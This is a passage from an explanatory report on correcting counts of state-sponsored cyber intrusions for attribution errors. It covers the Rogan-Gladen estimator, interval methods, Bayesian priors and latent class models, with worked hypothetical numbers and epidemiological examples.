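Some of the errors would not affect a count of state intrusions. In one case, the system confused APT28 with APT29, both Russian state groups, and in another it confused two North Korean state groups. But a system could also name the right country and mistake one of its criminals for its intelligence service, which would change the count. Rani and Shukla do not report how well AURA distinguishes governments from criminals, which is the comparison that matters here.

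The models in AURA are far weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so a newer system would probably score higher. A higher score would not necessarily mean more accurate labels, because the correct answers in the test are whatever a security firm concluded in its report. A system that reproduced every label would score 100% and repeat all of the firms' mistakes. *DeepAPT* has the same limitation, since its labels come from analyses by the security community.

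AURA's test is also easier than a real investigation. GPT-4o extracted the clues for each case from the firm's finished report, and the firm had already decided which evidence was relevant. An analyst starting an investigation has to pick out the useful clues from many that lead nowhere.

Automated attribution can apply the same rule to every case, but it can also reproduce experts' bias. If experts have tended to blame a particular government too readily, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and testing it against more of their labels will not reveal the problem. Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* that automated methods reduce the subjectivity and potential bias introduced by relying on experts, but this may not hold for methods trained on experts' labels.

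### What could count as the truth?

Measuring an error rate requires a **reference standard**, a more reliable judgement to compare the labels with. The closest thing in attribution is a confession that other evidence supports. Both cases in which officials first suspected a government ended in confessions or guilty pleas. The three changes in the other direction rest on findings by security firms and governments. Davis and colleagues reviewed 19 incidents and listed a criminal trial for only one, the 1986 intrusion at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

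Specificity should be easier to measure than sensitivity. Researchers could collect intrusions that ended in a criminal's conviction, give analysts the evidence available in the first weeks, and count how often they blamed a state. The result might still be biased, because criminals who get caught may leave clearer traces than those who don't. To measure sensitivity, researchers would need a similar collection of confirmed state intrusions, which is harder to assemble because governments rarely admit to them.

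Indictments are the most detailed public substitute. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry, the Bangladesh theft and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* describes shared code, email accounts that linked the attacks, North Korean internet addresses, and a front company affiliated with the country's military intelligence. This is much more evidence than most attributions offer, and other investigators can check parts of it. But the announcement also says that the charges are "merely accusations" and that Park is presumed innocent. Indictments are also selective. Prosecutors may not have charged anyone because they found no state involvement, or because they lacked evidence they could use in court.

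Sanctions add little evidence that a label is correct when they come from the same investigation as the criminal charges. The US Treasury sanctioned Park and the front company on the day prosecutors made the charges public, so a researcher should not count the two actions as separate confirmations.

Governments probably make few false formal accusations, because a mistake would be embarrassing. Bossert defended taking seven months to assign blame for WannaCry by saying that an error would have hurt America's reputation and security more than a quicker answer would have helped. The same caution leads governments to stay silent about many intrusions they may have solved. As of 2017, the United States had never officially blamed China for the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, though outside observers widely did. A researcher who treated silence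 as "non-state" would mislabel that theft. Davis and colleagues also warn that officials often publicise attributions for political reasons and keep the evidence secret, which makes errors hard for anyone else to find.

The value of a leak depends on who leaked it. Someone inside the organisation that carried out an attack may know directly who was responsible. For example, US officials leaked information about Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and that observers attribute to the United States and Israel. Officials on the victim's side can usually leak only their own inferences. Hartford Business Journal's *Four indicted in JPMorgan hack* reports that law enforcement officials initially described the intruders as having loose ties to the Russian government, a claim the later indictment did not support.

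Agreement between several firms or governments is convincing only if they reached their conclusions separately. When Bossert blamed North Korea for WannaCry, he said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had "seen our analysis" and agreed. They may have had evidence of their own, but agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than six independent investigations would be. Suppose two analysts each mislabel one intrusion in ten. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same intrusion one time in a hundred. If the second adopts the first's conclusions, both will be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement will provide no extra information. Statistical methods that combine labels from several sources therefore depend on assumptions about shared errors.

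Agreement is also hard to interpret because firms don't use a common method. Davis and colleagues found no standard procedure for assessing evidence and no universal scale of confidence. Firms may also be describing different intruders. At least three actors were inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank, so one firm could have correctly identified a criminal and another a state.

### Ranges for sensitivity and specificity

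Without a study that measures the two rates, anyone correcting a count has to estimate them from indirect evidence. The ranges below are judgements. They apply to labels that competent analysts assign after an investigation, using the working definition of a state intrusion, and exclude cases that nobody could label.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
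| **Specificity** | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

One starting point for sensitivity is the 0.74 calculated earlier from Verizon's 2025 labels for an analyst who relies on an espionage motive alone. Most analysts also look at malware, infrastructure and past behaviour, which should help them recognise some of the state intrusions that this rule misses. But Verizon's figure covers only incidents that someone had already recognised as a state's work. If states disguise some intrusions so well that every contributor calls them crime, the true sensitivity is lower than any estimate based on these labels. A range from 0.60 to 0.90 allows for both possibilities.

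Deliberate disguise is the main reason not to use a value above 0.90. False flags such as the "CyberCaliphate" messages can make a state intrusion look like someone else's attack, although the "state" label is still correct if the flag points to another government. States can also demand ransoms or hire criminals to make an operation look like ordinary extortion.

The evidence about specificity is better, because published counts limit how low it can be. As long as analysts are more likely to say "state" when a state was responsible than when it wasn't, the share of intrusions they label "state" is at least as large as their false alarm rate. State-affiliated actors appear in close to 15% of the breaches in Verizon's data where the type of external actor is known. Verizon's contributors therefore can't have blamed states for much more than 15% of the non-state breaches, so their average specificity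 is about 0.85 or higher. It would be exactly 0.85 only if states had carried out none of the breaches or the labels carried no information, and neither is plausible.

The true specificity is probably well above that minimum, because most criminals ask for money and give analysts little reason to suspect a government. For a dataset consisting mostly of ransomware, 0.99 would be reasonable. Attribution is harder for intrusions at technology firms, since criminals who want source code or an unreleased AI model choose the same targets as spies. Victims may also have a motive to blame states, because a company looks less careless if an intelligence service broke in than if a teenager did. Copycats like Odinaff cause more false alarms, and so do analysts who count hackers a government merely tolerates as state actors. A sensible lower limit for a dataset of technology firms is therefore 0.90.

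The range for specificity covers a tenfold difference in the false alarm rate, from 1% to 10%, though it looks narrower than the range for sensitivity. Among 160 non-state intrusions, a 1% rate would produce one or two false alarms, and a 10% rate would produce 16.

The right ranges depend on the source of the labels. Someone who counts only formal government accusations should assume a higher specificity and a much lower sensitivity, since governments often wait years or say nothing. Someone who uses press reports from the first week should allow for more false positives and more false negatives. The rates probably also vary between sectors and years, so a single pair of values is at best an average.

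The three invented sets of errors introduced earlier all fall within these ranges. Their sensitivities are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80, and their specificities are about 0.97, 0.95 and 0.91. When 40 intrusions are labelled as state-sponsored, the evidence is therefore compatible with a true number of 50, 40 or 30, and it does not show whether the labelled count is too high or too low.

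## How does the basic correction work?

Once a researcher has chosen values for sensitivity and specificity, a formula from epidemiology, the **Rogan-Gladen estimator**, can turn the labelled share into an estimate of the true share. Rogan and Gladen (1978) gave the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, where they showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

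### From the labelled share to the true share

An intrusion gets the label "state" either because a state carried it out and analysts recognised this, or because someone else did and analysts were mistaken. Correct "state" labels make up Se × π of all intrusions, and false alarms make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). The apparent share is their sum:

*p* = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

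*p* = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

and solving for π gives the estimator:

π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The same steps are easier to follow with counts. Suppose the analysts who labelled the 200 hypothetical intrusions have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. If states had carried out none of the intrusions, the analysts would still have labelled about 10 of them "state". Each state intrusion adds 0.65 to the expected number of labels, because its chance of getting the label is 0.70 instead of 0.05. The analysts applied the label 40 times, which is 30 more than expected with no state intrusions. About 46 state intrusions would account for the extra 30 labels (30/0.65), so the corrected share is 0.231 and the base rate is 0.092 per firm-year instead of 0.08.

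Other error rates lead to very different answers from the same 40 labels. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | State intrusions out of 200 | Base rate per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.231 | 46 | 0.092 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.167 | 33 | 0.067 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.375 | 75 | 0.150 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.200 | 40 | 0.080 |

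The bottom row uses the central values suggested earlier. With these values the errors cancel out, so the correction leaves the count unchanged. The rows that give 75 and 0 each use one error rate outside the suggested ranges, to show how much the formula can change a count.

The formula assumes that every intrusion has one of two labels and that the error rates apply to the analysts, cases and definition used for this dataset. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) call such rates "transportable" and suspect that the lack of them is the largest barrier to using the method. The simple version also applies one pair of error rates to every intrusion, regardless of the victim or year.

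The error rates can come from a dataset with a different share of state intrusions than the one being corrected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for language models that grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect. In their simulation, half of the answers to be graded were correct, while the share of correct answers in the dataset used to measure the grader's errors varied from 25% to 75%. Of the estimates they tested, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout.

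One of those alternatives is to multiply the number of "state" labels by the fraction of them that are right. In the hypothetical dataset, analysts with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 are right about 32 of their 40 "state" labels, or 80%. If states had carried out only 10 of the 200 intrusions, the same analysts would correctly label 8 of them and wrongly label 9 or 10 other intrusions as "state", so fewer than half of their "state" labels would be right. Applying the 80% to that dataset would therefore overestimate the number of state intrusions.

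### When the labels carry too little information

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. Analysts with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70 would label 30% of state intrusions "state", and 30% of other intrusions too. Their labelled share would be 30% whether states had carried out all of the intrusions or none, so no formula could recover the true share from their labels. Rogan and Gladen did not count such a procedure as a test.

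Just above that point, the formula gives an answer, but small changes in the inputs change it a lot. The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, which statisticians call **Youden's J**. With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.90, J is 0.20, and one additional "state" label among the 200 would add five state intrusions to the estimate. With the 0.70 and 0.95 used above, J is 0.65, and one more label adds about one and a half. A low J also magnifies mistakes in the assumed error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore recommends reporting J alongside any corrected figure and, when J is low, treating every estimate with more caution instead of just switching to another formula.

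### Estimates of zero or less

A sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 give a corrected share of zero. Analysts who wrongly blame states for 20% of non-state intrusions would produce 40 "state" labels from 200 non-state intrusions, so false alarms alone could account for all the "state" labels in the dataset. With a specificity of 0.75, they would produce 50 such labels, more than the dataset contains, and the formula would give about −15 state intrusions.

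The sensible conclusion is usually that the assumed specificity is too low. One well-documented state intrusion among the 200 would rule out a true share of zero. More generally, the estimate stays between 0 and 1 only if the apparent share is at least 1 − Sp and at most Se. For an apparent share of 0.20, specificity must be at least 0.80 and sensitivity at least 0.20. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, warns that results outside those limits are inconsistent with the error rates entered. Edwards and colleagues advise dropping inconsistent combinations when testing a range of values.

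Chance can also produce an impossible estimate, even when the assumptions are sound. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated about a million studies that measured error rates on samples of limited size. In 4% of them, the formula gave a share below 0 or above 1. Researchers usually replace a negative share with zero, which is a possible value but hides the conflict between the data and the assumptions. Flor and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to correct the estimate until someone has checked whether the error rates apply.

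A difference of one case in the study used to check a test can substantially change the corrected estimate, as in an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as their example. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. A separate study had compared the test with a more reliable one and found that it detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a correct negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. With those rates, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. If all 32 uninfected people had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had tested positive instead of one, it would have been negative. The evidence for the specificity of the "state" label is even weaker than 32 checked cases.

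### Which way the correction moves the count

The direction of the correction depends on whether misses or false alarms are more numerous. Misses make up (1 − Se) × π of all intrusions, and false alarms make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). The two are equal when the true share is

(1 − Sp) / [(1 − Se) + (1 − Sp)]

Lee and colleagues show that the apparent share is too high on average when the true share is below this break-even value and too low when the true share is above it. A researcher doesn't know the true share, but as long as J is positive, the expected apparent share falls on the same side of the break-even value as the true share. The correction therefore raises the share only if *p* exceeds the break-even value.

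For a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the break-even value is 0.05/0.35, or 0.143. The hypothetical apparent share of 0.20 is above this value, so the published count of 40 is too low and the correction raises it to 46. Lowering the specificity by five percentage points, to 0.90, raises the break-even value to 0.25. The published count is then too high, and the correction reduces it to 33.

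The same happens with real data, such as the state share of close to 15% in Verizon's 2026 edition. If Verizon's contributors had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected share would be about 13%. Raising the specificity to 0.99 would make it about 18%. These corrected shares are illustrations, not better estimates than Verizon's.

The rarer state intrusions are, the more the estimate depends on specificity, because there are more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. Bristol Vaccine Centre gives a medical example in its software documentation, in which 100 of every 1,000 people have a disease and the test has a sensitivity of 0.80. About 125 people test positive if the specificity is 0.95, but only about 85 do if it is 0.995. At a specificity of 0.978, the false positives and missed cases cancel out, and the number of positive tests matches the number of people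 with the disease.

When states carry out less than half of intrusions, a mistake in the assumed specificity shifts the corrected share more than an equal mistake in sensitivity. If the assumed sensitivity is one percentage point too high, the corrected share comes out too low by about π/J points. If the assumed specificity is one point too high, the corrected share comes out too high by about (1 − π)/J points. The second effect is (1 − π)/π times as large as the first, which is 4 times when states carry out 20% of intrusions and 19 times when they carry out 5%.

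In the hypothetical dataset, the narrow range suggested earlier for specificity matters as much as the wide one for sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.90 while holding specificity at 0.95 lowers the corrected share from 0.27 to 0.18. Raising specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 while holding sensitivity at 0.80 increases the corrected share from 0.14 to 0.24. Each change shifts the corrected share by about 0.10, although sensitivity moves by 30 percentage points and specificity by only 9.

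### How precise is a corrected share?

Even with the right error rates, the apparent share would vary by chance from one set of 200 intrusions to another. If the intrusions are independent, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of intrusions. The correction divides the apparent share by J after subtracting a constant, so it divides the variance by J squared:

Var(π) = *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n* × (Se + Sp − 1)²]

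For the hypothetical dataset, the standard error of the apparent share is 0.028. Dividing it by a J of 0.65 gives a standard error of 0.044 for the corrected share. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the corrected share, from about 0.15 to 0.32, or between 29 and 63 state intrusions. The interval for the apparent share is narrower, from about 0.14 to 0.26, but it is not an interval for the true share.

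This calculation treats the error rates as known exactly. Suppose instead that researchers estimated them by checking labels against the truth for *m* state intrusions and *r* non-state ones. Each estimated rate adds its own variance, multiplied by the square of its effect on the answer:

Var(π) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + π² × Se(1 − Se)/*m* + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*r*] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

If *m* and *r* are both 50, the interval widens to about 0.11 to 0.35, or 22 to 70 state intrusions. About half of the variance now comes from the limited number of intrusions, 35% from uncertainty about specificity and 14% from uncertainty about sensitivity.

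Collecting more labelled intrusions would therefore help only up to a point. With 2,000 intrusions instead of 200, but the same 50 validated cases of each type, the interval would still run from about 0.14 to 0.32. Gaining more confidence in the correction would then require better measurements of the error rates. Bristol Vaccine Centre's documentation gives the same advice for medical tests.

Researchers who could validate 100 intrusions would have to decide how many state and non-state cases to check. A rule derived by Lee and colleagues suggests roughly 60 non-state cases and 40 state ones for this example, but the interval would be only about 1% shorter than with an even split. Checking 80 non-state cases and 20 state ones would make it about 4% longer. Researchers could therefore check mostly non-state cases with little loss of precision, which helps because confirmed crimes are easier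 to collect than confirmed state intrusions.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because analysts label whole threat clusters rather than individual intrusions. If the 200 intrusions came from 40 clusters of five, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.42, even if the error rates were known exactly. When labels are assigned to clusters, using the number of intrusions in the formula makes the interval far too narrow.

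Correcting a share can also make it less accurate. The correction removes bias but adds variance, and Fiedler points to earlier epidemiological work showing that the corrected figure can be further from the truth on average than the raw one. Suppose that states carried out 5% of intrusions and that analysts had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. With 200 independent intrusions, the raw share would typically be off by about 4.2 percentage points, mostly because it would be too high. A share corrected with error rates from 50 validated cases of each type would typically be off by about 4.7 points. With 200 validated cases of each type, the corrected share would typically be off by about 3.3 points, making it more accurate than the raw share.

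### Which intervals can be trusted?

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Flor and colleagues checked whether the common methods achieve this. They drew 1,000 combinations of true prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes, with sensitivity and specificity each between 60% and 100%, and simulated 1,000 studies for each combination.

The four traditional methods gave intervals that were too short and contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time. Three of them, named after Clopper and Pearson, Blaker, and Sterne, treat the measured sensitivity and specificity as if they were exact. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own interval, allows for uncertainty in the error rates but relies on a normal approximation that performs poorly.

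Two methods came close to 95%. The Lang-Reiczigel interval, from 2014, adds a few imaginary observations to the data and then applies a formula much like the longer one above. For a 95% interval, it adds about two positive and two negative results to the main sample, and one correct and one incorrect result to each validation sample. As a result, a small validation study with no errors doesn't count as proof of a perfect test. In the hypothetical dataset with 50 validated cases of each type, the interval is about 0.09 to 0.35, slightly wider than the ordinary formula's 0.11 to 0.35.

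The other successful method was Bayesian. It represents the prevalence and both error rates as probability distributions and updates them with the data, so it always estimates a share between 0 and 1. Flor and colleagues slightly preferred it because its intervals were a little shorter and its estimates were better when the Rogan-Gladen formula gave impossible values.

The Bayesian intervals did worse in a later test. In the dissertation *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, Hársfalvi (2025) used the same 1,000 combinations but simulated 20,000 studies for each. The Bayesian interval's coverage fell below 93% in 7.7% of the combinations, and to 88.4% in the worst one. The Lang-Reiczigel interval's coverage fell below 93% in only 0.1% of them and never below 92.6%. Hársfalvi's new interval did about as well and was usually shorter when the true prevalence was below 20% or above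 80%. Reiczigel supervised the dissertation, but its results are more precise than the earlier ones because it simulated more studies per combination.

Either successful method would be reasonable for counting intrusions, and the choice between them matters much less than the error rates. Both methods also assume that the validation cases are representative, but convicted criminals may not be.

### The same correction in machine learning

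Computer scientists use the Rogan-Gladen formula under other names in **quantification**, the field of estimating how many items in a dataset belong to each class, without necessarily knowing each item's class. Counting a classifier's labels is called "classify and count", which *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) describes as the baseline that any proper method should beat. Applying the correction to that count is called "adjusted classify and count". In *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019), Tasche traces the method to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck, published twelve years before Rogan and Gladen's.

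A recent application estimates how common antibody resistance is in HIV. Laboratories can sequence many virus samples but can't afford to test each one for resistance. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) trained classifiers to predict resistance to two antibodies from the virus's genetic sequence, then used samples with known results to correct the estimated share of resistant viruses. Unlike the basic formula, their method uses the classifier's probability for each sample instead of only a yes or no.

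An analyst who records only "state" or "criminal" discards the information in those probabilities, including whether a label was nearly certain or a guess. In Tasche's simulations, the basic correction gave the longest intervals of all the methods compared, while methods that used the underlying scores gave some of the shortest. More accurate classifiers also led to shorter intervals, so the quality of the original labels still matters after correction.

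Research in machine learning also shows the risk of borrowing error rates. Fiedler examined language models that graded two other models' answers to biology questions. On the same task, one grader had a J of 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with a single pair of error rates could make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler could discover this because the questions had known answers, but researchers who study intrusions rarely have known answers to check whether one vendor's error rates apply to another vendor's cases.

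## What can be estimated when the error rates are unknown?

The Rogan-Gladen formula requires the sensitivity and specificity of the label "state", and nobody has measured either. The 200 hypothetical intrusions provide only one number, the 20% that analysts labelled "state", which isn't enough to determine sensitivity, specificity and the true share. The true share could be 0.20, if sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95, or 0.40, if analysts miss half of all state intrusions and never wrongly blame a state. To choose between these answers, researchers need more information, such as expert judgements about the error rates or extra labels for the same cases.

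### Replacing fixed error rates with distributions

A Bayesian correction starts with a **prior**, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about an unknown before seeing the data. For rates and shares, statisticians usually choose a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) suggests thinking of a beta prior as the information in an earlier sample of *a* + *b* cases, *a* of which were positive.

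These illustrative priors roughly match the ranges suggested earlier:

Se ~ Beta(20, 5)

Sp ~ Beta(76, 4)

π ~ Beta(1, 1)

The prior for sensitivity carries about as much information as checking 25 state intrusions and finding that analysts had labelled 20 correctly. Its mean is 0.80, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.63 and 0.93. The prior for specificity is equivalent to about 80 checked non-state intrusions, 76 of them labelled correctly. Its mean is 0.95, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.89 and 0.99. The flat prior for the true share treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. These 105 checked intrusions are hypothetical and only represent the confidence of the person choosing the priors. If a real validation study existed, its results could replace them. Flor and colleagues turn a study in which *x* of *n* labels were correct into a Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1)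 prior.

The next ingredient is the **likelihood**, the probability of the observed labels for given values of the unknowns. If the intrusions are independent, the number of "state" labels follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of each label is *p* = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π), as before. Multiplying the priors by the likelihood gives the **posterior**, the updated distribution:

P(π, Se, Sp | 40 of 200) ∝ *p*⁴⁰ (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰ × Se¹⁹ (1 − Se)⁴ × Sp⁷⁵ (1 − Sp)³

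A computer can approximate the posterior distribution by drawing many combinations of the three unknowns from the priors and weighting each by its likelihood. With a true share of 0.20, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, exactly 40 labels would occur about 7% of the time. With a true share of 0.40 and the same error rates, that would happen about once in 700,000 trials. A share of 0.40 is therefore plausible only with a much lower sensitivity, which the prior makes unlikely.

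The posterior mean for the true share is about 0.21. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.31, or from 22 to 62 state intrusions. If the model and priors are right, there is a 95% probability that the true share lies in this interval.

### Why more incidents stop helping

As with the Rogan-Gladen interval, collecting more incidents would narrow this interval only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number, 20% of them labelled "state", it would still run from about 0.13 to 0.28. The researchers would know the apparent share exactly, but they would have only the priors for judging which combination of true share, sensitivity and specificity had produced it.

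Medical researchers face the same limit. *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies* (Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues, 2004) calculated how many people a survey would have to test to measure how common a parasitic infection was among Cambodian refugees. With a single blood test, the 95% interval for prevalence would on average be at least 0.259 wide, however many people took the test. Adding a second, different test lowered that minimum to 0.198.

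Two researchers with different priors may therefore never agree. If both put sensitivity at 0.80, but one is certain that specificity is 0.90 and the other that it is 0.99, then even with unlimited data they would arrive at the corrected shares of 0.14 and 0.24 calculated earlier, and they could not tell from the labels which of them was wrong.

### How much the priors decide

A prior can move an estimate far from the raw count, as in the refugee study. Joseph and colleagues had results for 162 refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Stool examinations found the parasite in 25% of them, and blood tests were positive in 77%. Experts at a tropical disease centre thought that stool examinations detected only 5% to 45% of infections and that blood tests often reacted to something else. The researchers turned each range into a beta distribution, with the midpoint as the mean and a quarter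 of the width as the standard deviation.

With these priors, the stool results alone gave a median prevalence of 74% (interval 41% to 98%), three times the share that had tested positive. The two tests together gave 76% (interval 52% to 91%). If the experts had been wrong about how often stool examinations miss the parasite, the estimate from the stool results alone would have been wrong too.

Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2012), in *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation*, recommend the Bayesian method but warn that incorrect priors can make its results unreliable. They ask researchers to disclose their priors, explain how they chose them, and report results for several plausible sets. They prefer to call the result an "informed" prevalence rather than a "true" one. The same caution would suit a corrected estimate of the share of intrusions that are state-sponsored.

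One of the paper's examples also shows how the method can hide a wrong assumption. In a sample of 500 people, 25 test positive on a test with an assumed sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence of about −7% (the paper prints −48%, an arithmetic slip). The Bayesian model gives 0.48%, with an interval from 0.01% to 1.73%. A test with a specificity of 0.90 should give about 50 false positives in 500 uninfected people, and would give 25 or fewer less than once in 5,000 samples. The assumed specificity is therefore almost certainly wrong, which is obvious from the negative estimate but not from the more reasonable-looking Bayesian estimate with its narrow interval.

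When Speybroeck and colleagues let specificity vary from 0.85 to 0.95 and sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90, the estimate doubled to 0.96% and the upper limit rose to 3.07%. A researcher using this method on intrusions should therefore check whether the observed number of "state" labels is plausible under the priors.

Uncertainty about specificity can give the posterior two peaks. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalyses a Covid-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 1.5% of people tested positive on a test that had a 0.5% false positive rate in validation. The posterior had a second peak at zero prevalence, because false positives might have accounted for all the positive results. A dataset of mostly ransomware incidents with only a few "state" labels could produce the same pattern, which would make a single best estimate misleading.

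### Learning from disagreement

If several firms label the same intrusions, their disagreements contain information about how often each firm is wrong. A **latent class model** assumes that every intrusion belongs to one of two hidden classes, state or non-state, and estimates the class sizes and error rates that best explain the combinations of labels.

Whether the true share and the firms' error rates have a unique estimate depends on how many frequencies researchers can observe. With one firm, they observe only the share of intrusions labelled "state". Two firms produce four combinations of labels, but the four shares add up to 1, so only three are free to vary. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the true share and two error rates for each firm. The table continues this count, following *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter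 and Irwig, 1988). The count assumes that, among intrusions of the same true class, each firm's errors are independent of the others'.

| Firms | Groups of victims | Observable frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 2, with the same error rates | 6 | 6 |

Three firms are therefore enough for a single group of victims. Suppose three firms, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, independently label the 200 hypothetical intrusions, 40 of which states carried out. On average, 20.5 intrusions would get a "state" label from all three firms, 16.5 from two, 25.5 from one and 137.5 from none. The model could recover the true share and the error rates from these frequencies alone.

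It could also estimate the probability that each intrusion is state-sponsored. Of the 16.5 intrusions that two firms label "state", about 15.4 (93%) are state-sponsored. When only one firm labels an intrusion "state", the probability is 15%.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to fit such models to many raters, each with their own error rates. The algorithm starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority opinion. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater is wrong, then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing.

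Estimates can be imprecise even with a large sample. Walter and Irwig applied a latent class model to the readings of three specialists who had checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. That is only about 90 men with the condition, so the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 1% to 10%. Treating the majority's opinion as the truth would have lowered the estimated miss rates to 15%, 25% and 16%. A researcher who scores security firms against the industry consensus would probably overstate their accuracy in the same way.

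### Two firms and two groups of victims

Few intrusions are likely to have labels from three firms, since a victim has little reason to pay for three investigations. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two raters are enough if they label cases from two populations that differ in how common the condition is. Each population provides three frequencies, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns (two true shares and four error rates).

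Their example used two tuberculosis skin tests given to 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a Missouri sanatorium. The model put the prevalence of infection at 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. In the sanatorium study, 362 patients had tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The model's estimates were close to these rates, although they were made without data on who was infected.

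For intrusions, the two groups might be AI developers and small retailers. The method requires the share of break-ins by states to differ between the groups, and that share is probably larger at AI developers. But the method also requires each firm's error rates to be the same in both groups, which is hard to believe because criminals are harder to tell from spies at an AI developer than at a retailer. The difference in targets that makes the true shares differ probably makes the error rates differ too. More similar groups would make equal error rates more plausible, but if their true shares were equal, the method would have no unique solution.

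Even a model with enough data has a mirror-image solution. A true share of 0.20 with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 predicts the same labels as a true share of 0.80 with a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.20. Hui and Walter exclude the second solution by assuming that the tests are better than chance. The problem can make separate runs of Bayesian software settle on different answers. This happened in simulations for *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence* when the researchers left out informative priors and started the runs at random values.

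That assumption settles which class to call "state", but the class may still not match the working definition of a state intrusion. If every firm counts hackers as state actors when a government merely tolerates them, the model will put those hackers in the state class because the firms agree about them.

### When the firms' errors are related

Latent class models treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so they can overestimate accuracy when firms agree for other reasons. Security firms publish many of their attributions, and a firm that investigates later can read the others' conclusions. Firms may also use the same lists of malicious internet addresses and files, in which case a mistake in a list will mislead all of them. It is unknown how often firms agree for these reasons.

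Suppose the three hypothetical firms investigate a random half of the intrusions separately. For the other half, two of them adopt the third's conclusion. Each firm still has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. A researcher unaware of the copying then fits a model that assumes independent errors. The table gives the results for 200 intrusions, using the average frequency of each combination of labels.

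| True state intrusions | Labelled "state" by each firm | Model's estimate | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 | 13.7 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 40 | 38.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 70 | 72.4 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

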